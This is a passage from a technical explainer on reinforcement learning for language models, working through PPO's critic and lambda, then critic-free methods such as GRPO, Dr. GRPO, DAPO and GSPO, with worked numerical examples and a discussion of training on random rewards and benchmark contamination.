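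On the simulated robots, values of $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. Relying on the critic after a single step gave poor results. For a robot learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. Lambert gives 0.95 as the typical setting for language models. The InstructGPT paper doesn't state a $\lambda$ in its description of reinforcement learning.

### The clipped update and the critic's regression

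Answers from a large model are expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of the new probability of each token to the old,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and maximizes

$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\,\hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

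The clip function sets any ratio outside the range to the nearest endpoint. InstructGPT used $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If a token with a positive advantage started with a probability of 0.5, it stops contributing a gradient once updates on the batch raise that probability above 0.6. If its advantage is negative, it stops contributing below 0.4. The minimum makes the limit one-sided, so a token whose probability has moved the wrong way still contributes a gradient that corrects it.

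Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that 0 was a random policy's score and 1 was the best result on each task. The average score was 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $-0.39$ with the same repeated steps but no limit.

The critic learns from the same batch. Its target is the old prediction plus the estimated advantage, and it minimizes the squared error:

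$$\hat G_t = \hat V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \hat A_t, \qquad L^{\text{value}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat G_t)^2\big].$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the target is the reward obtained from that prefix to the end. The mean minimizes the average squared error, so with enough data the critic approaches the value. At smaller $\lambda$ the target includes the critic's own predictions for later prefixes, so a correction at the end of a long answer may take many updates to reach the beginning. Some developers use $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and a smaller $\lambda$ for the policy. Many programs also clip the critic's change from its old prediction, as they clip the policy's change.

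The advantages must be computed from the critic's predictions before this regression. If the critic had already been fit exactly to the rewards in the batch, every $\delta_t$ could be zero and the policy would learn nothing. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues therefore update the policy first. Programs that update both together store the old predictions for the same reason.

This setup requires four models in memory. If each has 7 billion parameters, Lambert estimates that the weights alone take up about 56 GB, a quarter of which is for the critic.

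### When critic errors change the training objective

Suppose that the critic's prediction is the true value plus an error, $\hat V(s) = V^\pi(s) + e(s)$. The error is zero for finished answers, where nothing remains to predict. Substituting this into the formula for $\hat A_t$ and averaging over everything that can happen after token $a_t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_t \mid s_t, a_t] = A^\pi(s_t,a_t) \;-\; e(s_t) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{k\ge 1}\lambda^{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}[e(s_{t+k}) \mid s_t, a_t].$$

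The error $e(s_t)$ concerns the prefix before the token, so it is the same whichever token comes next. It therefore acts as a baseline and drops out of the expected update. The errors in the sum concern prefixes that include the token, so they can differ from one possible token to another and do not cancel. At $\lambda = 1$, the factor $1-\lambda$ removes the whole sum, and the expected update depends only on the score and the KL penalty, however bad the critic is. At any smaller $\lambda$, the critic's errors also affect the expected update.

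Schulman, Moritz and colleagues prove that the expected gradient is correct if the advantage estimate is an unbiased estimate of the action value minus any quantity fixed before the token is chosen. They also describe $\lambda$ in terms of reward shaping, which means adding to each reward the change in some function of the state. If that function is the critic, the shaped reward is exactly $\delta_t$. Over a complete answer the added terms cancel, apart from the prediction for the starting prefix, so shaping by itself doesn't affect which policy is best. A $\lambda$ below 1 discounts the later terms, so the cancellation is incomplete. Even then, PPO uses only changes in the critic's prediction as added reward, unlike schemes that use the prediction itself as a reward at every step.

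Now let the critic in the running example be right about the start (0.5) and about step A (0.8), but give step B 0.9 instead of 0.2. The KL cost is left at zero to keep the numbers simple. The estimated advantage of opening with A is $0.3 + \lambda(R - 0.8)$. Since $R$ averages 0.8 after A, the expected value is 0.3 for every $\lambda$. For B the estimate is $0.4 + \lambda(R - 0.9)$, and $R$ averages 0.2, so the expected value is

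$$0.4 - 0.7\lambda.$$

Training favours B, the worse step, whenever this exceeds 0.3, which happens for every $\lambda$ below $1/7$. The table gives the expected update to the log-odds of A against B, and the variance of that update for one answer, when A and B are equally likely.

| λ | Expected advantage of A | Expected advantage of B | Expected update towards A | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
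| 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.025 | 0.031 |
| 1/7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.018 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | −0.265 | 0.141 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.15 | 0.040 |

Only the last row gives the correct update of 0.15. The row for 0.5 has less than half the variance of the last row, but also less than half the update, so bootstrapping with this critic doesn't improve the ratio of signal to noise. A larger batch would reduce the variance in every row but not change the expected update. This is why Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance, because even with unlimited data, a biased method can settle on a policy that small changes would improve.

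How long such an error lasts depends partly on its direction. If the critic overrates B, the policy writes B more often, the answers fail, and the critic gets many training examples that contradict its prediction. Underrating A is harder to correct, because a policy trained with heavy bootstrapping will abandon A, leaving the critic with few examples that could correct its estimate.

Even an error that is the same for every prefix can matter. If the critic is too high by a constant $c$ on all unfinished answers, the formula above gives the true advantage minus $c\,\lambda^{D-1}$ for a token with $D$ tokens left, including itself. With $c = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage of ending the answer now is reduced by 0.3, while that of a token followed by 20 more is reduced by only 0.11. The overestimate therefore pushes the policy to keep writing, and an underestimate pushes it to stop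 early, regardless of the answer's quality.

### How length changes the balance

In the formula for $\hat A_t$, the estimate that runs to the end of the answer has weight $\lambda^{D-1}$. For a token with 100 others after it, this weight is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, when $\lambda = 0.95$. More than 99% of the weight goes to estimates that stop earlier and use the critic's prediction in place of the score.

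A walking robot, by contrast, earned a reward from the simulator for its forward speed at every step, a hundredth of a second apart, so an estimate that looked 20 or 30 steps ahead contained 20 or 30 rewards. In a language model, the only rewards before the last token are the KL penalties, so early in a long answer nearly everything the estimate contains about quality comes from the critic. The style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues relied less on the critic because their answers had 24 tokens, compared with up to about 1,000 for InstructGPT. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final score in those tasks would still have a weight of 0.31 at the first token.

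In the two-step example, the reward arrived right after the critic's one wrong prediction. In real text, the critic's prediction after B might stay at 0.9 for $m$ tokens before the mistake becomes apparent or the answer ends. The expected advantage of B is then $0.4 - 0.7\lambda^m$, and training favours B when $\lambda^m$ falls below $1/7$.

| λ | Weight on the score, 100 tokens before the last | Weight on the score, 1,000 tokens before the last | Tokens of continued error before training favours B |
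|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 38 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 194 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1,945 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | never |

At the usual setting, 38 tokens, or a sentence or two, are enough. The same setting was nearly harmless in the two-step problem, but it reverses the update in an answer the length of a paragraph. Length alone doesn't cause the reversal. If the critic's predictions reflect the failure within a few tokens, the damage is limited even in a very long answer, because the estimate then draws on correct predictions.

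Long answers also give developers the most reason to bootstrap. For scores between 0 and 1 and no baseline, Wei and colleagues derive an upper bound on the variance of the update from one answer, and this bound is proportional to the answer's length. Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves that noise in the update, except for what the baseline removes. PPO with the usual settings has failed outright on long reasoning problems, and several fixes adjust $\lambda$ or the critic's training.

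### What disturbs the result at λ = 1

Critic errors cancel exactly at $\lambda = 1$ for a plain policy gradient on complete answers. The original PPO often used segments shorter than an episode, and its estimate at the end of a segment includes the critic's prediction even at $\lambda = 1$. Language-model training usually avoids this because every answer runs to its end and receives a score, but the errors return if a program cuts off an answer and uses the critic's prediction for the missing part.

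Clipping is a more common problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) notes that it biases the gradient estimate. Clipping has no effect on the first update to a batch, because all ratios equal 1. From the second update on, whether a token still contributes to the gradient depends on the sign of its estimated advantage, and therefore on the critic.

Suppose that earlier updates on a batch have already raised the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.65. The ratios are 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B, both outside the clipping range. Without clipping, the expected gradient would be 0.137 towards A for any baseline. With clipping and a critic that correctly assigns the start a value of 0.5, correct answers that open with A no longer contribute to the gradient, while wrong ones still do, and the reverse holds for B. The expected gradient becomes $-0.046$, a mild pull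 back towards the old policy. A value head can output more than the highest possible score. If the critic assigns the start a value of 1.2, every advantage is negative and the pull doubles to $-0.091$. Clipping therefore lets the critic affect the expected update, but only through tokens whose ratios are already outside the range. InstructGPT split each batch into eight parts and used each part once, so this effect could influence every update on a batch except the first. Lambert observes that with a single update per batch, PPO reduces to the plain policy gradient with generalized advantage estimation.

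Many programs also normalize the advantages by subtracting their mean over the batch and dividing by their standard deviation. The mean includes each answer's own reward, so it isn't strictly a baseline. If there is one advantage per answer, subtracting the mean only scales the expected update by $1 - 1/N$ for a batch of $N$ answers, a reduction of 0.2% when $N$ is 512. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. In a batch of problems like the running example, the advantages of the opening steps have a standard deviation of 0.5 under an exact critic. If the critic is too high by 0.5 on half of the problems and too low by 0.5 on the others, the standard deviation rises to 0.71 and every update in the batch shrinks by about 30%. The division doesn't change the direction of a batch's update, but it gives more weight to batches whose estimates happen to vary less, so the average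 update may not point exactly along the true gradient. Common optimizers such as AdamW respond little to the overall size of the gradient, so a uniform shrinkage has less effect with them.

The remaining disturbance doesn't pass through the advantages at all. To save memory, some systems put the value head on the policy's own network, and training then minimizes one combined loss,

$$L(\theta) = -L^{\text{clip}}(\theta) + c\,L^{\text{value}}(\theta),$$

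where Lambert gives 0.5 to 1 as the usual range for $c$. The squared error now changes weights that the policy uses to choose tokens. It is largest where the critic is most wrong, and it pushes those weights towards better prediction, whatever that does to the text. A baseline's errors average out over the policy's choices, but these changes have no reason to.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which predates InstructGPT, gave the critic a separate network of the same size as the policy so that the critic's updates would not partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. When the two share a network, training the critic can alter the policy even if every advantage is exact. Separating them requires holding an extra full-size model in memory.

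## Methods without a critic, from REINFORCE to GRPO

At $\lambda = 1$, PPO's critic serves only as a baseline, and a baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on the token chosen next. The rewards of other answers to the same prompt can provide that number without a second network. Most published reasoning models since 2025 use some version of this method. Removing the critic keeps its errors out of the update, but the most common version also rescales the rewards, which changes the policy's training objective.

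### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the policy gradient in its plainest form. The model writes an answer, the program scores it, and the weights change by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $b$ the baseline. Every token of the answer gets the same multiplier, $R - b$. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of his course, lists the usual choices for $b$: the average reward over the batch, a moving average of recent rewards, or a learned value function, which turns the method back into one with a critic.

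A batch average ignores the difficulty of the prompt. On a problem that the model nearly always solves, a correct answer would still earn a large positive multiplier. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids this by sampling $K$ answers to each prompt and comparing each one with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k} R_j.$$

The model generates the answers independently, so the other answers' rewards do not depend on the tokens in answer $k$. Subtracting their average as a baseline therefore leaves the expected update equal to the gradient of the expected reward.

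GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. It subtracts the average reward $\bar R$ of the whole group of $G$ answers, including the answer's own reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Including the answer's own reward in the average has little effect, because it only multiplies the RLOO advantage by the constant $(G-1)/G$, which adjusting the learning rate can offset. Dividing by the standard deviation has larger effects.

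In the running example, the four answers had rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5, so GRPO gives the correct answers $+1$ and the wrong ones $-1$. (Some programs divide by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation, which gives $\pm 0.87$.)

| Answer | REINFORCE, no baseline | RLOO | GRPO | True advantage of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-correct | 1 | +0.67 | +1 | +0.3 |
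| A-correct | 1 | +0.67 | +1 | +0.3 |
| A-wrong | 0 | −0.67 | −1 | +0.3 |
| B-wrong | 0 | −0.67 | −1 | −0.3 |

RLOO and GRPO both penalize A, the good opening in the third answer. The full group still moves the model towards A, because A also opened both correct answers and B opened a wrong one.

The group average estimates the value of the prompt, $V(\text{start})$, quite well. For the opening step in the example, the estimate from one answer has a variance of 0.10 with no baseline and 0.04 with section one's exact baseline. Using the average of three other answers as the baseline gives 0.061, and using the average of 63 gives 0.041. More answers to the same prompt cannot provide a value for the prefix after A or B. A critic estimates that value, though not always reliably.

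GRPO keeps PPO's clipped term for each token. With $C_{i,t}$ for that term at token $t$ of answer $i$, computed with the advantage $\hat A_i$, and $|y_i|$ for the number of tokens in the answer, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_i\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\big(C_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}\big)\right].$$

The KL penalty now stands beside the advantage instead of inside the reward, in the form

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

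where both probabilities are those of token $t$ after its prefix. In the original experiment, DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question, set $\beta$ to 0.04 and made a single update on each batch, so the clipping had no effect. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### Why developers dropped the critic

*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the last token while the critic has to be accurate at every token. GRPO also suits the way reward models are trained, since both involve comparing answers to the same question.

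Lambert counts three models in memory when training without a critic: the policy, the reference model and the reward model. Dropping the KL penalty removes the reference model, and a verifier can replace the reward model, which leaves only the policy. These methods save memory but require sampling many answers to each prompt. DeepSeek had already used GRPO to train its large general model by the time of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

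GRPO spread in 2025, when DeepSeek used it to train R1 and R1-Zero to reason. Alibaba's Qwen team used a variant called GSPO for its Qwen3 models, and MiniMax trained its M1 model with another, CISPO. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training models of up to 30 billion parameters with GRPO and its variants on one or a few graphics processors. Some open work kept the critic: Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 2025 attempt to reproduce R1-Zero, used PPO. Closed laboratories mostly don't disclose their algorithms. Lambert names OpenAI's o1 as an example of a model trained with methods of this family, but OpenAI has not published which method it used or whether it included a critic.

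### What dividing by the standard deviation optimizes

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward on that prompt is $p$, and REINFORCE and RLOO follow its gradient, $\nabla p$. The standard deviation of such a reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a large group, GRPO's mean and standard deviation come close to these true values, and the expected update becomes

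$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives this result as one case of a general rule. It shows that many algorithms for binary rewards perform gradient ascent on an increasing function $h(p)$, averaged over the prompts, and that the choice of advantage determines $h$. For REINFORCE, $h(p) = p$. For fine-tuning on correct answers alone, with each prompt's update averaged over its correct answers, $h(p)$ is close to $\log p$. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would make $h(p)$ close to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

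The slope of $h$ is the weight a prompt receives. For plain expected reward, it is 1 everywhere. For GRPO, it is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$, 3.3 at $p = 0.9$ and 7.1 at $p = 0.02$. These figures hold for large groups with no clipping, KL penalty or division by answer length.

The assumption about group size matters because real groups are often small. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for finite groups. The table gives its values for three group sizes, with groups of identical rewards counted as zero.

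| Success rate p | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 | Large-group limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.02 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

With four answers per prompt, GRPO gives a prompt with a 2% success rate almost the same weight as one with a 50% success rate. The harder prompt produces four wrong answers 92% of the time, and a group with identical rewards has zero advantages and contributes nothing to the gradient. The rare groups with a correct answer get a large multiplier, which roughly makes up for the groups that contribute nothing. GRPO therefore stays close to expected reward with groups of four, but with groups of 64, as in the original experiment, it gives the harder prompt nearly three times the weight of the other.

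A larger weight also doesn't always mean a larger step, because $\nabla p$ shrinks near the extremes. If a single parameter, the log-odds of success, determines $p$ for a prompt, then $\nabla p = p(1-p)$. The expected-reward step is then 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.02 at $p = 0.02$. With large groups, GRPO's steps are 0.5 and 0.14. GRPO's step is still larger at $p = 0.5$, but by a factor of 3.6 instead of about 13.

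*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) tested this in a simulation of 6,000 such prompts, using groups of eight and difficulties taken from a real set of maths problems. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17% of GRPO's total gradient. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had reached an average success rate of 0.99. However, each simulated prompt had its own weight, so improving on one prompt could not lower the success rate on another.

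All prompts share the same weights in a language model, so the choice of $h$ matters most when improving one prompt hurts another. Suppose a change raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 2% to 3% and lowers it on another from 50% to 48%. Expected-reward training would discourage this change, because the expected reward summed over the two prompts falls by 0.01. GRPO would encourage it, even with the same verifier and answers, because $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ in its idealized objective rises by 0.064 on the hard prompt and falls by only 0.040 on the other.

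Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain $p$, and they compare the dispute to one between two standard loss functions for classifiers. A model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would reach the same optimum under all of them. Trained models rarely answer every prompt correctly, so the choice of function matters more in practice than the comparison suggests. Davis and Recht concede, however, that its effects across many prompts are hard to predict. They also point out that none of these methods can learn from a model's samples if the model never produces a correct answer.

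Dividing by the standard deviation creates a different problem when the reward has several parts. Suppose all four answers to a prompt are wrong, but two earn a bonus of 0.01 for being short. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are $+1, +1, -1, -1$, the same as if two answers had been correct. A developer may have intended the bonus to break ties between correct answers, but it supplies the entire training signal on the hardest and easiest prompts, where the answers are all wrong or all right. *EFRame* (2025) warns that training may then reward wrong answers for being short or penalize correct ones for being long, and recommends binary rewards where possible.

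### The objective with a KL penalty

When a KL penalty is present, training can settle at a balance between reward and closeness to the reference model. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out this balance for GRPO, ignoring clipping and treating each answer as a single choice whose probability can be set freely. The usual penalized objective leads to the policy from section one, which multiplies the reference probability of an answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. GRPO instead settles where

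$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - \big(\bar A(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar A]\big)/\beta},$$

with $\bar A(y)$ for the average advantage that answer $y$ would receive in a group.

Part of the difference comes from the penalty. The standard KL penalty averages the log-ratio over the policy's own answers. The quantity $D$ has the same average when the policy being trained wrote the answers, but its gradient is that of a divergence averaged over the reference model's answers. GRPO therefore penalizes the policy heavily for abandoning any answer that the reference model would give. Vojnovic and Yun find it unclear whether DeepSeek intended this.

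The rest comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Take a prompt with two possible answers, each with a reference probability of 0.5, and let $\beta = 0.04$. Under the standard objective, the policy chooses the better answer almost always if the rewards are 1 and 0, but only 56% of the time if they are 0.51 and 0.50. Under GRPO with large groups, it chooses the better answer 99.96% of the time in both cases, because the division removes the size of the reward gap. In groups of two, the advantage is $+1$ for the answer with the higher reward and $-1$ for the other, and the policy chooses the better answer 98% of the time.

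The implied reward, computed from the policy with the formula from section one, then favours the better answer by about 0.31 whether the true gap is 1 or 0.01. This is harmless with a binary verifier, which produces no small gaps. But a reward model does produce them, and a difference of 0.01 between two of its scores may be only error. The standard deviation also shrinks as the policy settles on one answer, so the KL penalty loses weight relative to the reward when the policy has moved furthest from the reference policy.

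Both departures are easy to undo. Vojnovic and Yun show that weighting the penalty by the probability ratio restores the standard KL divergence, and that not dividing by the standard deviation preserves the size of the reward gap. With both changes, the objective is close to the usual one of expected reward minus a KL penalty.

### Answer length and Dr. GRPO

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this growth to the factor $1/|y_i|$ in GRPO's objective, though many readers took it as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. The factor divides an answer's advantage by its length, so a wrong answer with an advantage of $-1$ gets $-0.01$ per token if it has 100 tokens, but only $-0.001$ if it has 1,000. GRPO therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token than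 short ones, and rewards short correct answers more per token than long ones.

This changes the training objective, partly because of the baseline. If we ignore the standard deviation, the expected update follows the gradient of the average of $(R-b)/|y|$, with $b$ held fixed. At $b = 0.5$, a wrong answer of 100 tokens counts as $-0.005$ and one of 1,000 tokens as $-0.0005$, so lengthening a wrong answer raises the average. At $b = 0$, every wrong answer would count as zero, so lengthening it would have no effect. Subtracting a baseline normally leaves the expected update unchanged because it shifts the value of every possible answer by the same amount, but dividing by length makes that amount depend on the answer's length.

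*RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides experimental evidence for the same mechanism. It compared two versions of a filtered fine-tuning method, one trained only on correct answers and the other on both correct and incorrect answers. The version trained on both produced longer outputs.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, and a constant such as the maximum answer length replaces $|y_i|$. Apart from the clipping, this is RLOO up to a constant factor. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using MATH questions and a verifier. Answers lengthened under both methods as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept lengthening after the reward began to level off. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was about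 the same. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of length normalization alone, but the longer wrong answers under GRPO are what length normalization would be expected to produce.

Methods with a critic can have length bias too. Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided the loss by answer length, although PPO's formula for language models doesn't include this division. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pre-training, where every text fills a window of fixed length, so the divisor is constant. A measured rise in answer length may therefore depend on this one line of code, regardless of the reward or critic.

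Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards causes what Liu and colleagues call difficulty bias, in which prompts with nearly uniform rewards get more weight. Davis and Recht would call it a choice of $h$. Both descriptions are accurate, since the update is a biased estimate of the gradient of $p$ but, in the idealized case, follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ exactly. Dividing by length is harder to defend as a choice of objective, because few developers would want to favor long wrong answers over short ones.

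### DAPO and GSPO

*DAPO* (2025), short for "decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization", keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation but changes four other parts of the method. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives the reason for each change.

The clipping range becomes asymmetric, from $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient. A higher upper limit lets the probability of rare tokens rise further, which encourages exploration. The loss also divides by the total number of tokens in all the answers instead of averaging within each answer first. Every token in a group then counts equally, which removes most of GRPO's bias toward long wrong answers. The reward also includes an explicit penalty for overlong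 answers.

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards prompts on which all answers are correct or all are wrong, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. With a purely binary reward, the discarded groups have zero advantages, so replacing them makes the average update larger and less noisy without changing its expected direction. If the reward includes a length penalty, discarding these groups does change the expected direction. The change is useful because *EFRame* found that side rewards dominate in these groups.

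Verma notes that DAPO reported beating R1-Zero on AIME, a US mathematics competition, with half as many training steps, and that its plain GRPO run scored far lower. That headline comparison applied all four changes at once, so it gives little evidence about the effect of any one of them.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) addresses the ratios instead. GRPO computes a ratio for every token but has only one advantage for the whole answer, and over a long answer a single token with an extreme ratio can dominate the update. GSPO replaces the separate ratios with their geometric mean,

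$$\rho_i = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\Big),$$

and clips the answer as a unit. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.1% more likely, the answer as a whole has become 2.7 times more likely, but $\rho_i$ is only 1.001. The geometric mean is therefore stable at any length, though it isn't the ratio that would exactly correct for the change in policy.

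According to Verma, GSPO stops the collapse that token-level ratios cause in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, and a small update can switch a token to different ones and abruptly change its probability. But GSPO keeps the biases that Dr. GRPO targets, because it uses the same standardized advantages as GRPO and the gradient of $\rho_i$ contains the factor $1/|y_i|$. On the first update to a batch, when every ratio is 1, GSPO and GRPO without a KL penalty make the same change to the weights.

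CISPO, the MiniMax method, limits the ratio but keeps every token in the gradient. In PPO, GRPO and DAPO, a token outside the clipping range can drop out of the gradient, depending on the sign of its advantage. Experiments with meaningless rewards suggest that this detail can have visible effects.

### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train language models on rewards unrelated to correctness. In the most extreme case, a random number generator decided which answers earned a reward of 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, still improved by 21.4 percentage points on the 500-problem test set MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Other model families, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, mostly didn't benefit from the spurious rewards.

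A random reward is independent of the answer, so every answer has an expected advantage of zero. Without clipping, the expected update from the reward is also zero, and training should only change the weights at random. Shao, Li and colleagues therefore looked for an explanation in the clipping.

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that the old policy gave a probability of 0.9 has a clipping range of 0.72 to 1.08. Its probability cannot exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit. If it falls below 0.72, clipping discards further downward pushes but keeps upward ones. Random advantages therefore tend to push a likely token back up after such a fall, while clipping never limits its rise. A token with a probability of 0.02 has a range of 0.016 to 0.024, so it reaches the upper limit after an increase of only 0.004. On balance, the policy shifts further towards what it already tends to write.

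Qwen2.5-Math already tended to write solutions as program code, without running it, and was more often right when it did. During training with spurious rewards, the share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90%. When the researchers removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. If this account is right, the direction of training came from the clipping rule and the model's existing tendencies, with no contribution from the reward and no critic involved.

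The account does not explain why those habits raised scores so much on this particular test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argued later that year, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during pre-training. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark published after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen's rate fell to zero. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these problems, correct rewards improved the model steadily and random rewards did not.

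The two explanations are compatible. Clipping can explain why training on random rewards makes a policy favor outputs it was already likely to produce, and contamination can explain why this helped Qwen on MATH-500. The new arithmetic problems are the stronger evidence about whether the random-reward gains reflected real improvement, because reinforcing existing tendencies alone gave no steady gain on them.

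Liu and colleagues had found another reason for caution with the same models. Averaged over five mathematics test sets, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2% with the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's own prompt template, and zero with the template from the R1 work. Training that starts from a template can therefore gain many points by recovering an ability that the template had suppressed. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version on grade-school problems, its accuracy on much harder ones nearly doubled, which fits this reading. For these reasons, gains with Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 are poor evidence of what a model learned from a reward, unless the method also works on other models and on problems written after their training data was collected.

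## Repaired critics and measured comparisons with GRPO

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit, so a sound opening is penalized along with a later mistake. An accurate critic could distinguish the sound opening from the mistake. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) that value functions will make reinforcement learning more efficient, because a model could learn that a line of reasoning was unpromising long before finishing the answer. He added that developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, but more slowly. How much time a critic saves depends on how accurate it is and how much data each update uses.

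### Testing a critic against fresh attempts

An experimenter can measure the true value of a prefix by having the model complete it repeatedly. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used this method in *VinePPO* to test the critic of a carefully tuned PPO run. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH problems with a reward for correct answers, split the model's solutions into reasoning steps, and generated 256 new continuations from each step. The share of correct continuations estimates the value of that prefix with a standard error of at most about 0.03.

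The critic did well on the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in rewards that its predictions account for. This lay between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks. Yet at best about 65% of its predictions came within 0.05 of the measured value, and it often gave high values to prefixes from which the model almost never succeeded. Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training it did little better than random guessing. Its errors grew towards the end of the answers, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones vary more.

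A critic can have high explained variance and still be unable to rank steps. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 or 0.05 based only on the problem has an explained variance of 0.81, but it gives all five candidate steps the same value.

Such a critic would be a useful baseline at $\lambda = 1$, where it is used only to predict the reward, but it would provide almost no signal at a low $\lambda$, where the update depends on how its predictions change from one prefix to the next. Kazemnejad and colleagues ran PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which had worked best in their search between 0.95 and 1. The critic's poor ranking therefore added noise to the updates in that run but, clipping aside, didn't bias their direction.

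VinePPO, their alternative, replaces the critic with sampling. At every step boundary, it samples nine continuations from the current policy and uses their average reward as the estimated value of that prefix. Every token in a step receives the same advantage, which is the difference between the estimates after and before the step. This is bootstrapping, but the estimates are unbiased for any prefix, so the expected update is correct even with one continuation per boundary. In the running example, sampling nine continuations from the start and nine after the opening would reduce the variance of the opening step's update to 0.011, compared with 0.04 when using an exact baseline and the obtained reward. Smaller differences remain hard to detect. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, the estimated gain has a standard error of about 24 percentage points.

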